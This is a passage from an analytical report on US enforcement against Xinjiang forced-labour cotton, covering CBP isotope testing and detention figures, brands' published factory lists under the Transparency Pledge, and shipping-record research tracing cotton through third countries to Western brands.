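Having goods stopped is expensive even for an importer that eventually wins. Mondaq's *CBP Just Rewrote The Forced Labor Rulebook* explains that the importer usually pays for storage until the decision, and that CBP can demand a bond of three times the goods' value. If the importer fails to provide information about even one supplier in the chain, CBP treats the whole submission as insufficient, so an honest importer can lose its goods because a supplier such as a yarn trader doesn't respond.

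Officials told Reuters that a clean isotope test alone was not enough to clear a detained shipment. One reason is that importers often test yarn or fabric early in production, and Choy pointed out that those samples do not necessarily represent the goods at the port. The importer could instead test the detained garments, but Eurofins quotes 15 working days for its test, which would use up about three weeks of the 30 days.

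Even a perfect test of the right garment would not resolve every question in the case. Miller & Chevalier's *CBP's Latest Forced Labor Rulings Offer Insight into Documents Needed* describes two rulings from May 2021, before the present law, on clothes that CBP had detained under an order against the paramilitary Bingtuan. The importer proved that the raw cotton in its men's shirts came from outside China. CBP still refused to admit them, because firms linked to the Bingtuan had processed the cotton and the importer had no production records to show that they had done so without forced labour. An isotope test would have supported the importer's account of where the cotton grew, but it would not have changed the outcome. CBP later withdrew the rulings from its database, saying that it had posted them in error after the importer had dropped its protest, and did not comment on their reasoning.

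The same gap exists under the current law, which also covers goods from listed firms wherever their cotton grew. The United States sanctioned Esquel, a Hong Kong textile group that denies using forced labour, in November 2024. Reuters' *How firms linked to sanctioned Chinese cotton giant sell clothes* (2026) found that three closely related garment makers in Vietnam had since exported at least $5 million of cotton goods to the United States while buying much of their cotton from Esquel. Reuters could not establish whether the exported clothes contained cotton from Esquel or Xinjiang. An isotope test might detect Xinjiang cotton, but it could not identify American cotton that Esquel had spun.

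### The 2024 and 2026 guidance

CBP issued its first detailed guidance on isotope tests on November 12, 2024, according to Oritain's *3 Key Insights from CBP's New Isotopic Testing Guidance for UFLPA Compliance*. The guidance advises importers on choosing a laboratory but does not set up a licensing scheme. GHY's *Isotopic Testing*, a customs broker's summary, lists accreditation under ISO 17025, a robust geographic reference library and proven proficiency among the criteria. The laboratory should keep a chain of custody for each sample, and its report should describe the product, give the sample's origin and include a statistical confidence level. Eurofins adds participation in proficiency tests and the ability to build statistical models, and notes that no standardised method exists.

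These requirements address several weaknesses in commercial testing. A chain of custody makes it harder for a supplier to send the laboratory better cloth than it ships, as long as someone other than the supplier starts the record. But neither summary lists a minimum number of reference samples from Xinjiang and its neighbours, or published false positive and false negative rates.

CBP says in the guide that even with more laboratories it "does not have the capacity to test all U.S imports", and it encourages importers to pay for their own tests, in a passage quoted in The Seam's *CBP Update Isotopic Testing Guidance*. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, CBP also warns importers against relying entirely on these tests and advises them to test early because results take time.

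In June 2026 CBP replaced its 2022 guidance on the Xinjiang law with an 89-page document on all its powers against forced labour. Its announcement mentioned process maps, sample notices and lists of recommended supply-chain documents for high-priority sectors, but not laboratory tests, which appear in an appendix to the guidance. McAllister and colleagues report that CBP may use the tests to assess claims about origin and the risk that a supplier has mixed in other material. Steptoe describes them as a way to help validate information. Most of the guidance concerns certificates of origin, purchase orders, proof of payment and production records that trace the goods back to the raw material.

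A positive test can give CBP a reason to detain a shipment, but an importer cannot use a negative test in place of the documents needed to release it. This is reasonable given the limits of the tests, but it makes a false positive hard to contest, because the importer has to answer it with documents that the test result has cast doubt on. CBP could reduce this risk by keeping part of the sample for a second laboratory and giving the importer the delta values.

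### Laboratories and detentions

CBP's testing capacity has grown. In 2023 it bought all its tests from outside providers. By September 2024 it planned to open isotope laboratories in Savannah, Los Angeles and New York within months, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, described the three laboratories as developed by the summer of 2025. CBP does not appear to have published how many samples the laboratories have tested or how many were positive.

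It has published the number of shipments it stops. The textile figures below include shoes and count shipments stopped since June 2022, when enforcement of the law began. The May 2023 figure is calculated as 17.6 per cent, the textile share, of all 4,269 stopped shipments.

| Date | Textile shipments stopped so far |
|---|---|
| March 3, 2023 | 631 |
| May 2023 | about 750 |
| December 2024 | 1,963 |
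| Around January 2025 | 1,996 |

The 2023 figures, from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, work out at roughly 75 textile shipments a month, and the later ones, from Barnes & Thornburg's *China-Based Cotton Companies Added to UFLPA Entity List*, at roughly 60. CBP processed more than 2.8 million import entries of all kinds in December 2024 alone. Kim Glas of the National Council of Textile Organizations told The Wall Street Journal in 2023 that the numbers were "completely underwhelming", as quoted by Quartz. Her members compete with imports, but the small number of shipments relative to total entries supports her criticism.

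By the end of May 2023 CBP had stopped about 750 textile shipments, and the three early test batches contained 86 items. Even if every item came from a different stopped shipment, the tests covered only about 11 per cent of those shipments. Unless CBP ran many other tests, it must have based nearly nine in ten of these stops on something else, such as trade data, allegations or a supplier's name.

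Of the 1,996 textile shipments, CBP had denied entry to 1,274 and released 649, and 73 were pending. CBP can deny entry for incomplete documents alone, so the denials include an unknown number of shipments whose cotton came from outside Xinjiang.

Since early 2025 the trend has been harder to follow. In a letter from Democratic members of Congress, DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi (2025) calculated that CBP stopped an average of 1,062 shipments a month across all goods from November 2024 to March 2025, and 224 a month from April to August. A CBP spokesperson told The Capitol Forum that the average for the fiscal year to date was 565 a month, up from 383 the year before. Both sets of figures can be right, because the fiscal year began in October and its average includes the winter peak. CSIS had also reported 14 stops in July 2025, a number that CBP later raised to 184 on its website after a reporter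 asked about it.

In 2026 CBP began counting each import transaction separately and revised its definitions, according to its *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update*. McAllister and colleagues put the value of textiles detained from October 2024 to April 2026 at $9.6 million on the new basis. The old series had reached $90.42 million by about January 2025. That would be a drop from about $2.9 million a month to $0.5 million, but the new definitions may account for some of it. The Wire China's *Has Trump Shelved The Uyghur Forced Labor Law?* (2026) found that enforcement had appeared to slow before the method changed, so the change probably does not explain the whole decline.

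Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026) reports that an executive order in June 2026 made forced labour a priority for customs enforcement. In July the government added 43 companies to its list, the first additions since January 2025. In September a bipartisan group in Congress was still asking for an explanation of the decline, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Chris Smith (2026).

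Detentions fell in the spring of 2025, just as CBP was expanding its laboratories. If testing had been the main constraint on enforcement, they would probably have risen. The members of Congress suspected that CBP had moved staff to work on the new tariffs. Whatever the reason, decisions about where to direct officers seem to have affected the number of detentions more than the ability to analyse cotton did.

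### Changes in sourcing

There is better evidence that importers changed where they buy. CSIS cites a November 2024 study by Sheng Lu of the University of Delaware, which found that US imports of cotton clothing from China fell in the law's first two years, while American cotton exports to China, Vietnam and Bangladesh rose. It also cites a RAND analysis, which found that direct imports of all goods from Xinjiang fell steeply between December 2021, when the law was signed, and the first quarter of 2023. In its *Fact Sheet* (2024), DHS, which oversees CBP, credits its own enforcement with shifting cotton supply chains away from China, but gives no figures for the shift.

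Customs tests can hardly explain the fall that RAND measured. Only the first of the three known batches dates from before the end of the period RAND studied, and CBP had other ways to stop goods shipped directly from Xinjiang. The ban is a much more likely cause. Lu's figures could reflect the ban too, although tariffs and prices also influence where firms buy clothes and cotton. Importers may also have kept Xinjiang cotton out of goods for the United States while their suppliers sold that cotton elsewhere.

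The tests may have had more influence through importers' own precautions. Retailers and laboratories told Reuters that firms used isotope analysis to check that suppliers bought only from approved places such as the United States or India. Spinners have a reason not to cheat if they know customers may test their yarn, and customers have a reason to test it if CBP might do so later. But the retailers do not publish how many samples fail or how many suppliers they drop, so the size of this effect is unknown. The effect also depends on the ban, because importers would have much less reason to pay for tests if they did not risk losing shipments.

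Comparing countries can isolate the effect of a ban more clearly. CSIS describes a BBC investigation that used isotope tests on tomato purée labelled as Italian. Some of the products on sale in Britain and the European Union contained Chinese tomatoes, but none of those tested from the United States did. Nobody appears to have published a similar test for cotton, comparing the same brands' shirts in the United States and Europe. The finding of Xinjiang cotton in 19 per cent of 822 products shows at most that some banned cotton still enters the United States, because there is no comparable figure from before the American ban or from a market without one.

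No public data separate the effect of customs testing from the effect of the ban. CBP lets users sort its detention statistics by industry, country of origin, type of goods and outcome, but not by whether a laboratory tested the shipment. Adding that category would show how often a positive test led to an exclusion and how often importers overcame it with documents. Testing a few hundred randomly chosen textile shipments each year would also show whether the share containing Xinjiang cotton was falling, if the laboratory kept the same method.

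### Parcels worth less than $800

For years, much of the clothing Americans ordered from foreign websites avoided the usual customs process. Under the *de minimis* exemption, a parcel worth less than $800 could enter without duties or the ordinary declaration, as Bloomberg Government's *US Escalates Search for Forced Labor Ties in Textiles From China* explained in 2024. The ban on forced-labour goods still applied to these parcels, but officers had little information to help them pick out suspicious ones.

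In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security announced more screening of small parcels, including isotope tests, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department does not appear to have published the results, so there is no way to tell whether parcels contained Xinjiang cotton more often than container shipments did.

President Trump suspended the exemption in 2025, for goods from China and Hong Kong in May and for those from other countries in August. Congress also voted that year to repeal it from July 2027. Until then, the suspension rests on presidential orders, which a court or a later order could overturn.

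Ending the exemption gives officers more data for choosing which parcels to test, but it does not make the tests any faster. A laboratory needs about as much time to test one T-shirt from an envelope as one from a container of ten thousand. Testing parcels is therefore most useful when CBP can link a positive result to a seller and then look more closely at everything else that seller sends.

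## Published factory lists and their measured effects

Unlike US customs, workers, unions and journalists cannot demand the names of an importer's suppliers, so they depend largely on what brands choose to publish. Many brands now publish lists of the factories that make their goods. Most of these lists cover only the factories that sew and finish the garments, and reveal little about the cotton. Some brands have published factory lists for two decades, which is long enough to study the effects.

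### What the Transparency Pledge requires

The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed on April 24, 2013, killing more than 1,100 garment workers. Almost no public information existed about which brands bought clothes from the factories inside. According to Human Rights Watch's *Follow the Thread* (2017), labour advocates had to interview survivors and search the rubble for labels to identify the brands.

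Around 2000, student campaigners persuaded American universities to require companies that made clothes with college logos, including Nike and Adidas, to publish lists of the factories that made them. In 2005 both companies extended their lists to all their products.

In 2016 nine trade union federations and rights organisations, including Human Rights Watch, formed a coalition and drew up the Transparency Pledge, a minimum standard of five fields for published factory lists.

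| Field | What the brand must publish |
|---|---|
| Name | The full name of every authorised production unit and processing facility |
| Address | The address of each site |
| Parent company | The company that owns the business at the site |
| Products | A broad category: apparel, footwear, home textiles or accessories |
| Workers | One of four size bands, from under 1,000 to over 10,000 |

The brand must publish the list in English on its website, in a spreadsheet or another searchable format, and update it regularly, for example twice a year.

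These rules address faults the coalition found when it examined the lists of 23 companies in 2016. Some lists had no street addresses, so nobody could find the factories. Others left out subcontractors, or covered only some of the company's brands or products with no note that they were partial.

The Pledge covers the factories that cut and sew garments and the brand-approved subcontractors they use for finishing work such as printing, embroidery and laundry. Human Rights Watch calls all of these tier 1. The Pledge does not cover fabric mills, spinning mills, gins or farms, so a brand can meet it in full without naming any firm that handled raw cotton. Adidas and Puma had been publishing factory lists for more than a decade when the NDR investigation reported Xinjiang cotton in their clothes in 2022, and those lists could still have been entirely accurate.

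### How many brands publish

The coalition asked 72 companies to adopt the Pledge. By April 2017, 17 had agreed to meet it in full, including six that had never published a list. Another five fell just short. Ten of the companies that had never published a list did not reply.

By late November 2019, according to Human Rights Watch's *Fashion's Next Trend* (2019), 39 companies met the standard or had promised to, more than twice as many as in 2017. But 17 of the 39 were not among the 72 companies first approached. Of those 72, the number that met the standard or had promised to rose only from 17 to 22. Another 29 published at least names and street addresses, and 18 still published nothing.

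Companies do not always publish what they promise. The sports retailer Decathlon told the coalition that it would begin publishing supplier information in 2017, but it was among the 18 in 2019. In 2025 it scored zero for traceability in a survey by the campaign group Fashion Revolution.

In February 2019, the board of the Fair Labor Association, an American organisation that monitors its members' factories, adopted a rule requiring members to publish their tier 1 lists by March 2022. The association's *Supply Chain Transparency* sets out the same five fields as the Pledge but requires an update only every 12 months. Members that persistently fail to comply can lose their affiliation. In 2019, the association gave Human Rights Watch an estimate of more than 50 affiliated brands and retailers.

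The German Partnership for Sustainable Textiles met more resistance. It surveyed 75 member companies, and 62 replied. Of these, 17 were willing to publish supplier information, 19 would share it within the partnership, and 26 refused to disclose it at all. The partnership left publication voluntary.

Fashion Revolution's surveys of large brands give the longest series on tier 1 lists.

| Year | Brands surveyed | Share publishing a tier 1 list |
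|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 12.5% |
| 2017 | 100 | 32% |
| 2018 | 150 | 37% |
| 2019 | 200 | 35% |
| 2025 | 200 | 53% |

The sample kept changing, so the percentages do not track the same companies. The share of brands with a list fell between 2018 and 2019, although the number rose from 55 to 70. Human Rights Watch gives a fairer comparison for the earliest group of 40 brands. Five of them published lists in 2016, and about 45 per cent eventually did.

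Growth has since nearly stopped. Supply Chain Dive reported a figure of 52 per cent for 2023. *What Fuels Fashion?* (Simpliciano, Barry and colleagues, 2025), Fashion Revolution's latest survey of 200 brands with annual turnover of at least $1 billion, put it at 53 per cent and described a plateau. In that survey, 35 per cent of brands named processing facilities and only 7 per cent, or about 14 brands, named suppliers of raw materials. The 35 per cent probably overstates how many brands name their mills, because the survey counts laundries and embroiderers, as well as spinners and weavers, as processing facilities.

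Simpliciano and colleagues also report that 90 brands scored zero for traceability. Publicly listed companies did better than private ones, with 39 per cent of the 136 listed companies scoring zero compared with 58 per cent of the 64 private ones. Simpliciano and colleagues criticise investors because 59 per cent of the brands that scored zero belong to listed companies, but listed companies made up 68 per cent of the whole sample.

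Karadeniz (2026), in the Turkish newspaper article *Dünya moda devlerinin iyi ücret taahhütleri kağıt üstünde kaldı*, reports on the September 2026 edition of Fashion Checker, a project of the labour rights network Clean Clothes Campaign. Of the 110 brands covered, 41 per cent published data on the facilities in their supply chains, and 3 per cent published wage levels at those sites. The 41 per cent figure is lower than the earlier survey's, but the two surveys cover different brands, so the difference does not mean that brands have withdrawn their lists since 2025.

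### One factory with several names

A worker who wants to know which brands buy from her factory would have to search dozens of separate lists. Human Rights Watch reports that some lists are in formats that software cannot easily read, and that some brands spell the same factory's name differently or give slightly different addresses. A search for one spelling can miss lists that use another.

The Open Apparel Registry, now Open Supply Hub, combines factory lists from many sources in a free public database and map, and gives each site a single record and identifier. The difficult part is deciding whether an entry on a new list refers to a site already in the database.

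Suppose one brand lists "Rahman Fashions Ltd., Plot 14, Ashulia" and another lists "Rahman Fashion Limited, 14 Main Road, Ashulia, Dhaka". (Both entries are invented.) Record-matching software typically works in four steps:

1. It standardises the text by removing capitals and punctuation and treating "Ltd." and "Limited" as the same word.
2. It looks up the address on a map, so that it can compare locations as well as words.
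3. It scores how closely the new entry resembles existing records.
4. It merges entries with a high score, creates a new record for those with a low score, and leaves doubtful cases for a person to decide.

Close matches can arise by chance in a large database. If one in 1,000 other sites had a name this similar, one in 50 had an address this similar, and the two similarities were unrelated, a database of 50,000 sites would contain about one false match (50,000 × 0.001 × 0.02). The software couldn't tell it from the right one by name and address alone, but the Pledge's parent company field can help. If only one in 20 of the wrong sites also shared the parent company, the expected number of false matches would fall to 0.05.

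If the database's matching software merges two factories into one record, a brand may get the blame for abuses at a site it has never used. If the software creates two records for one factory, a worker may find one brand and miss another that could have helped her.

When a factory is correctly matched across brands' lists, a union can see every brand that has declared it and approach them together, which matters when no single brand buys enough to influence the factory. The union can also compare the entries. If one brand reports fewer than 1,000 workers at a site and another more than 5,000, at least one list is wrong or out of date. Agreement is weaker evidence that the figure is right, because both brands may have copied it from the factory.

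Human Rights Watch notes that brands generally publish only their current factory lists. But a worker with a complaint about last year needs to know which brands were buying from the factory then. An archive of old lists can show this, as well as when a brand dropped a factory.

### Effects on factory conditions

Campaigners expect published factory lists to improve conditions by helping workers identify the brand and report problems, so that the brand presses the factory to fix them. A list helps mainly with identifying the brand. In the 2026 Fashion Checker results, a quarter of the brands had no public channel through which workers could safely complain. Where a channel exists, the brand still has to act, and the worker may face retaliation.

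The first step seems to work, at least for researchers. In a 2026 study of Bangladeshi factories certified under LEED, an international green-building label, Clean Clothes Campaign used public supplier lists and interviews with workers to link the factories to 14 well-known brands. The 14 included Decathlon, Zara and Walmart, which had all scored zero for traceability in Fashion Revolution's 2025 survey. The links to these three probably came from the interviews, unless the brands had begun to publish lists in the meantime. The study shows that researchers use supplier lists, but can sometimes link factories to brands without them.

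Company statements are weaker evidence. *The Benefits of Transparency* (Archila, 2019), which argues the business case for the Pledge, quotes managers at H&M and Nike. The H&M manager wrote that publishing had encouraged suppliers to take responsibility for their performance, but that it had also left the company more exposed to public criticism than others. The Nike manager called transparency the starting point for working with other brands. Archila's organisation belonged to the coalition behind the Pledge, and the managers were describing their own companies' policies. Neither manager gave a count of violations before and after publication.

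Archila cites a 2008 case study of Nike and Levi Strauss by the legal scholar David Doorey to support the idea that a listed supplier will behave better to protect its reputation. A case study can explain how managers decide to publish and what they do differently afterwards. But both companies chose to publish, so the study has no comparison with a similar company that kept its suppliers secret. Any improvement at their factories could have come from audits, public pressure or larger orders at the same time.

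Measuring the effect of a list requires a comparison group. Suppose inspectors find an average of ten violations in each factory before its name becomes public and seven afterwards. Over the same period, the average at similar factories whose names stay private falls from ten to eight. The estimated effect of publication is then

(7 − 10) − (8 − 10) = −1

Publication would account for a fall of one violation per factory, not three. The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without publication, which is doubtful if brands choose when to publish. A brand might wait until its factories have improved, or drop the worst ones first. Dropping them would lower the average number of violations per factory even if no factory had changed.

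The Fair Labor Association's deadline is better for measuring the effect of publication because its members did not each choose the date. A researcher could compare factories that first appeared on a public list because of the rule with those that other members had already published. Both groups would be subject to the same association's monitoring, so that monitoring would not explain a difference between them. Researchers would have to exclude factories that another brand had already publicly named.

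Complaints could rise after publication because workers now know whom to contact, so an increase might mean the list is working. Inspections by people who don't know which factories are newly listed would be a more reliable measure than the number of complaints.

Studies of general disclosure laws cannot fill this gap. Archila explains that the California Transparency in Supply Chains Act and the UK Modern Slavery Act concern a company's policies and procedures and leave it wide discretion over how to comply. A company can describe its policy against forced labour without naming a factory. Any effect of such a law on working conditions would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of a factory list, which gives workers a name and address to act on. The French duty of vigilance law also differs from a factory list, because it requires companies to look for abuses and prevent them.

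Supporters of the Pledge are cautious about what it can do by itself. Human Rights Watch says that transparency alone does not improve working conditions. Archila thinks disclosure at the Pledge's level is unlikely to improve a company's sourcing by itself, and recommends changing purchasing practices as well.

The 2026 Fashion Checker results support that caution. Clean Clothes Campaign named Benetton, Levi's, Adidas, Uniqlo and H&M among the brands with the lowest scores for progress towards a living wage. Four of the five were among the companies that met the Pledge or had promised to by 2019, and Uniqlo's owner had published a list of its core factories. A brand can therefore be open about where its clothes are made and still do poorly on pay there. The results do not show that lists hold wages down, and the campaign may have singled out famous names.

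### The competition objection

Companies that refused to publish often argued that a list would help their competitors, as the retailers KiK, Inditex, DICK'S Sporting Goods and The Children's Place did in 2017. A good factory takes time to find, and a rival that knows its name could offer it larger orders or copy the brand's sourcing strategy. Smaller companies worried about losing reliable suppliers to bigger customers. Buying agents, who find factories for brands, feared that brands would use the lists to deal with factories directly.

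These fears are plausible, but competitors could already get much of the information, so secrecy tends to keep it from workers more than from rivals. Some factories advertise their customers, and many brands share supplier names and audit reports through industry databases. Customs records also link many American importers to foreign factories, but most workers' groups cannot afford subscriptions to them.

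KiK also cited competition law. Human Rights Watch replied that Adidas, H&M and others had published factory lists for years under the same European rules. This is good evidence that publishing a list need not break the law, although publishing would not protect a company that used supplier information to fix prices.

All 17 companies that had committed to the full Pledge by April 2017 were still meeting it or promising to meet it in November 2019, which also suggests that publishing did them little commercial harm. If competitors had begun taking their best factories, at least some would probably have withdrawn. But companies with especially valuable suppliers may never have published, so this record cannot rule out that publishing would harm them. Some brands may also have accepted losses because withdrawing their lists would have looked worse.

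A database kept by the Worker Rights Consortium, a labour monitoring group, partly addresses this problem. More than 2,500 companies that made goods with university logos had to disclose their factories to it, whether or not they would have chosen to. Most were far smaller than Nike, and some had revenues of less than $300,000 a year. Human Rights Watch says it knows of no published research showing that nearly two decades of such disclosure harmed small companies. That is reassuring, though few people may have looked for such harm. A researcher could test for it by checking whether factories on the database left small customers for larger ones more often than factories that had never been listed.

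Some companies offered to disclose their suppliers privately. Inditex gave its list to IndustriALL, a global union federation, and Mango proposed opening its own to the coalition or to people who registered with the company. Private disclosure achieves part of what campaigners want, because the union can use such a list to raise problems with the brand. However, journalists and workers outside the union still cannot check the lists.

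A factory list is less useful to workers if it leaves out the brands each factory supplies. The Bangladesh Accord, a safety agreement that brands and unions signed, published the names of the factories it covered and the results of its building inspections. It did not reveal which brands used each factory, so a worker could find out whether her building was safe without learning which company to ask for repairs.

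### Sites missing from a list

A factory list is the brand's own declaration. Simpliciano and colleagues award points for what a brand publishes without verifying it. A list may include factories that have made nothing for the brand in months and omit workshops that sew its shirts.

Unauthorised subcontracting is the most obvious gap in published factory lists. A factory with too many orders sends some of the work to another factory, often smaller and less regulated, without telling the brand, so the brand cannot list it. IISD's *Why Transparency in Fashion Matters* describes how a brand can evade responsibility by pointing to its contract with a reputable factory and claiming that it could not have known about the subcontractor.

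A public list makes that gap visible to people who know where the work is done. A worker who finds a brand's labels in an unfamiliar workshop can now check whether the brand has approved it, which she couldn't do before the list was published.

| | On the brand's list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Brand's goods found at the site | Consistent with the list | Possible unauthorised subcontractor, omission or outdated list |
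| No goods found | Possibly an old entry, or no current orders | No conflict with the list |

How much weight a missing name deserves depends on how complete the list is. If it covers a share *k* of the sites that the brand has authorised, an authorised site will be missing with probability 1 − *k*. An unauthorised one will always be missing. The absence therefore multiplies the odds that the site is unauthorised by

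1 / (1 − *k*)

For a list that covers 95 per cent of authorised sites, the factor is 20. The retailer Woolworths told the coalition in 2017 that its list covered more than 40 per cent of its clothing supply chain. If that meant 40 per cent of its sites, the factor would be only about 1.7, and a site's absence from the list would be very weak evidence that it was unauthorised. This is why the coalition asked companies to state what share of their factories they published and what they had left out. Spelling errors also weaken the evidence, because a listed site may appear to be missing.

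A brand could also leave an authorised factory off its list to avoid embarrassment. If someone finds the brand's labels there, the brand has to admit that the list was incomplete or deny that it approved the site. Investigators can check a denial against purchase orders and the factory manager's account. A brand with no public list would not have to choose between these positions.

It is unclear how much unauthorised subcontracting is prevented by publishing factory lists. Human Rights Watch and Archila both argue that lists help expose it, but neither gives its rate before and after publication. The check also relies on someone at the workshop knowing about the list and being willing to speak, even though the workshop could lose its orders and its workers their jobs as a result.

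The workforce figures offer another check. If a factory with 300 workers ships as many similar shirts as its neighbours with 3,000, it is probably subcontracting some of the sewing. The Pledge's lowest band makes this harder to detect because it puts factories with 100 and 900 workers in the same category. Some brands, including Nike and Patagonia, publish more detailed workforce figures than the Pledge requires.

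A few brands have also begun to name lower-tier suppliers. By 2019 C&A, H&M, Levi Strauss and Patagonia were publishing some information about spinning or textile mills. Anyone can compare those names with the US government's list of firms linked to forced labour in Xinjiang. But a spinning mill left off a brand's list is much harder to notice than a sewing workshop left off it. Workers who sew a shirt can see the brand's label, while workers at a spinning mill usually can't tell which brand's clothes their yarn will end up in.

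## Shipping records used to trace cotton through third countries

Cross-border yarn shipments generate records. Researchers have used these records to connect Chinese mills with Western brands without help from either.

### What a bill of lading records

A shipping company issues a bill of lading when it accepts cargo. The document lists the sender and recipient, and usually the ports, date, weight and a description of the goods. Some customs authorities release these details, and companies such as Panjiva collect them in databases that subscribers can search by company name.

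Each bill of lading covers one shipment. To follow cotton through a country such as Indonesia, a researcher needs a bill for the fabric that arrives at a garment factory and another for the clothes that leave it. Neither bill records which fabric went into which clothes. The researcher has to infer that from the dates and the descriptions of the goods, which sometimes include the fibre content or a style number.

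A shipping record for fabric does not state where the cotton was grown, so researchers look for evidence in annual reports, company registers and local news. These may reveal that a mill owns a subsidiary in Xinjiang or receives a subsidy for shipping cotton out of the region. A brand's published supplier list can confirm that the brand uses the mill. For example, researchers at Sheffield Hallam University found Luthai, one of the Chinese firms they were investigating, on the list of main fabric mills published by Fast Retailing, which owns Uniqlo.

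### From five Chinese firms to 103 brands

*Laundering Cotton*, Murphy's 2021 study at the university, is the best-known use of this method for cotton. Direct shipments of cotton goods from Xinjiang to the United States had almost stopped over the previous two years, but the region still grew most of China's cotton, so the researchers wanted to know how the cotton was leaving the country.

The tracing began with United Nations trade statistics. From 2016 to 2019 China exported $59.6 billion of raw cotton, yarn, thread and fabric, and more than 52 per cent of it went to Bangladesh, Vietnam, the Philippines, Hong Kong, Indonesia and Cambodia. The United States took less than 2 per cent, although it was the largest buyer of Chinese cotton goods overall. This fits the theory that other countries turn Chinese fabric into clothes for American shops, but the statistics do not show which firms are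 involved.

To find the firms, the researchers chose five large Chinese textile companies (Huafu, Lianfa, Luthai, Texhong and Weiqiao) and searched two years of bills of lading in Panjiva for their customers. They then searched for those customers' own exports.

| Step in the chain | Firms | Evidence for the link to the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese yarn and fabric makers | 5 | Company reports, state media, transport subsidies |
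| Intermediary manufacturers | 53 | Bills of lading for yarn and fabric |
| International brands | 103 | Mostly bills of lading for finished goods |

Some chains were longer. Huafu often sold yarn to a fabric mill in one country, which sold cloth to a garment factory in another.

The researchers picked the five companies for their known ties to Xinjiang and accessible shipping records. A search that began with more Chinese mills would probably have found more than 103 brands, so the figure is not an estimate of how many brands have a connection to Xinjiang cotton. It also counts every brand equally, regardless of how much it buys. Guess replied that it was buying from only one of the listed manufacturers, which accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of its business, and that half of those goods were not cotton.

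Sheffield Hallam University said in a press release, *New report exposes forced labour connections in global retail brands' supply chains* (2021), that more than 100 brands "could be at risk" of using cotton produced with forced labour. That wording is fair because, as Murphy acknowledges, the records cannot establish with certainty that any particular brand received Xinjiang cotton.

### Matching fabric to clothes

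A garment factory may have hundreds of fabric suppliers, so its purchases from a Chinese mill are weak evidence that any one shirt contains that mill's fabric. To strengthen the inference, the researchers looked for clothes with the same fibre content as the fabric. The table gives their main example for each Chinese company. Winnitex is a fabric maker that the study treats as a Texhong subsidiary, and New Lanka Trading is a Sri Lankan customer of Huafu.

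| Supplier, manufacturer and buyer | Supplier's share of the manufacturer's cotton imports | Supplier's share of matching fabric |
|---|---|---|
| Lianfa, Eam Maliban, Banana Republic | Just over 1% | All three shipments |
| Luthai, Starpia, Uniqlo | Not given | Apparently all |
| Winnitex, Andalan Mandiri Busana, J. Crew | About 17% | Over 40% |
| New Lanka Trading, Hela Intimates, PVH | Just over 22% | No distinctive blend |
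| Weiqiao, Yunus, Royale Linens | 48% | No distinctive blend |

Lianfa had only a 1 per cent share of the supply to Eam Maliban, a Sri Lankan factory, but it was the only recorded source of a fabric made of 59 per cent cotton, 39 per cent polyester and 2 per cent elastane. Eam Maliban shipped trousers with exactly that composition to Banana Republic, so Lianfa is a far more likely source of the cloth than its share alone would suggest.

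The researchers found the trousers' style number on J. Crew's website, but the match is weaker than this suggests, since more than half of the recorded shipments of that type of fabric may have come from other suppliers. Matching by composition doesn't help at all with pure cotton, because too many mills make it.

"All" also refers only to shipments in the database. If Starpia, an Indonesian factory, had bought the same cotton-linen blend from an Indonesian mill, the fabric would not have crossed a border, so no import record would exist.

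### Exposure and content

Even a perfect match between fabric and clothes would show only that the brand used a particular mill's cloth. That cloth may not contain Xinjiang cotton, because a mill that buys cotton in Xinjiang may also buy it in Texas or Brazil. Shipping records therefore show exposure, meaning that Xinjiang cotton had a route into the brand's clothes, but not whether a given shirt contains it.

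The evidence that the five companies used Xinjiang cotton varies in strength. It is clearest for Huafu, which advertised cotton fields of about 1.3 million acres in the region and received more than 80 million yuan in subsidies for shipping cotton out in 2020. It is less clear for Luthai, which sold its Xinjiang subsidiary in August 2020. Murphy considers it very likely that Luthai kept buying cotton there, partly because it received similar transport subsidies that year. But the annual figure includes the months before the sale, so it does not show whether Luthai kept buying afterwards.

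In the Uniqlo example, the fabric match is convincing, but the origin of the mill's cotton is in doubt. In the PVH example, the yarn maker's use of Xinjiang cotton is well documented, but the evidence linking its yarn to a particular Tommy Hilfiger T-shirt is weak.

A rough calculation gives a sense of the amounts. If a share *x* of a mill's cotton comes from Xinjiang, and the mill supplies a share *m* of a manufacturer's cotton material, the average share of Xinjiang cotton that reaches the manufacturer's goods by this route is

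*e* = *x* × *m*

Weiqiao's chairman said in 2015 that a third of its cotton came from Xinjiang. Weiqiao supplied 48 per cent of the yarn and fabric that the Pakistani manufacturer Yunus imported, so about 16 per cent of the imported material would have come from Xinjiang. The figure could be higher, since Weiqiao later bought more Chinese cotton. The share in Yunus's total output would be lower, because Yunus also spun its own yarn.

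That 16 per cent could mean that every sheet contained some Xinjiang cotton, or that 16 sheets in 100 were made entirely of it and the rest contained none. The shipping records would be the same in both cases. If Yunus and Weiqiao kept the materials apart, a customer that insisted on American cotton might have received only sheets free of Xinjiang cotton.

### What the companies replied

The researchers wrote to every company they named, and Sheffield Hallam University published the replies. By the last update in October 2022, twenty of the companies behind the 103 brands had replied, along with two of the Chinese firms and five intermediary manufacturers. The researchers said they could not independently verify the replies.

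Texhong objected most strongly, saying that more than 70 per cent of its cotton came from outside China and that its Xinjiang mill had sold most of its yarn to Chinese companies. It said it had agreed in September 2021 to sell the mill and had completed the sale on November 5, shortly before the study appeared. It also said Winnitex used no Chinese cotton. The researchers found no public evidence to confirm or refute the sale or the claim about Winnitex.

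The claim about Winnitex matters most because Winnitex is the only link to Xinjiang that the study lists for eight of the 53 manufacturers. If Texhong is right, those eight links carried no Xinjiang cotton. But Texhong described its relationship with Winnitex inconsistently. In December 2021 it said that it did not control Winnitex and was relying on what Winnitex had told it. Two months later it called Winnitex "our subsidiary". The sales within China do not rule out exports, because the buyers could have made the yarn into fabric and exported it.

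Lianfa replied that the cotton for its export business was "mainly" imported. This is plausible, since a mill can use Chinese cotton for domestic customers and imported cotton for foreign ones, but bills of lading cannot show whether a mill does this.

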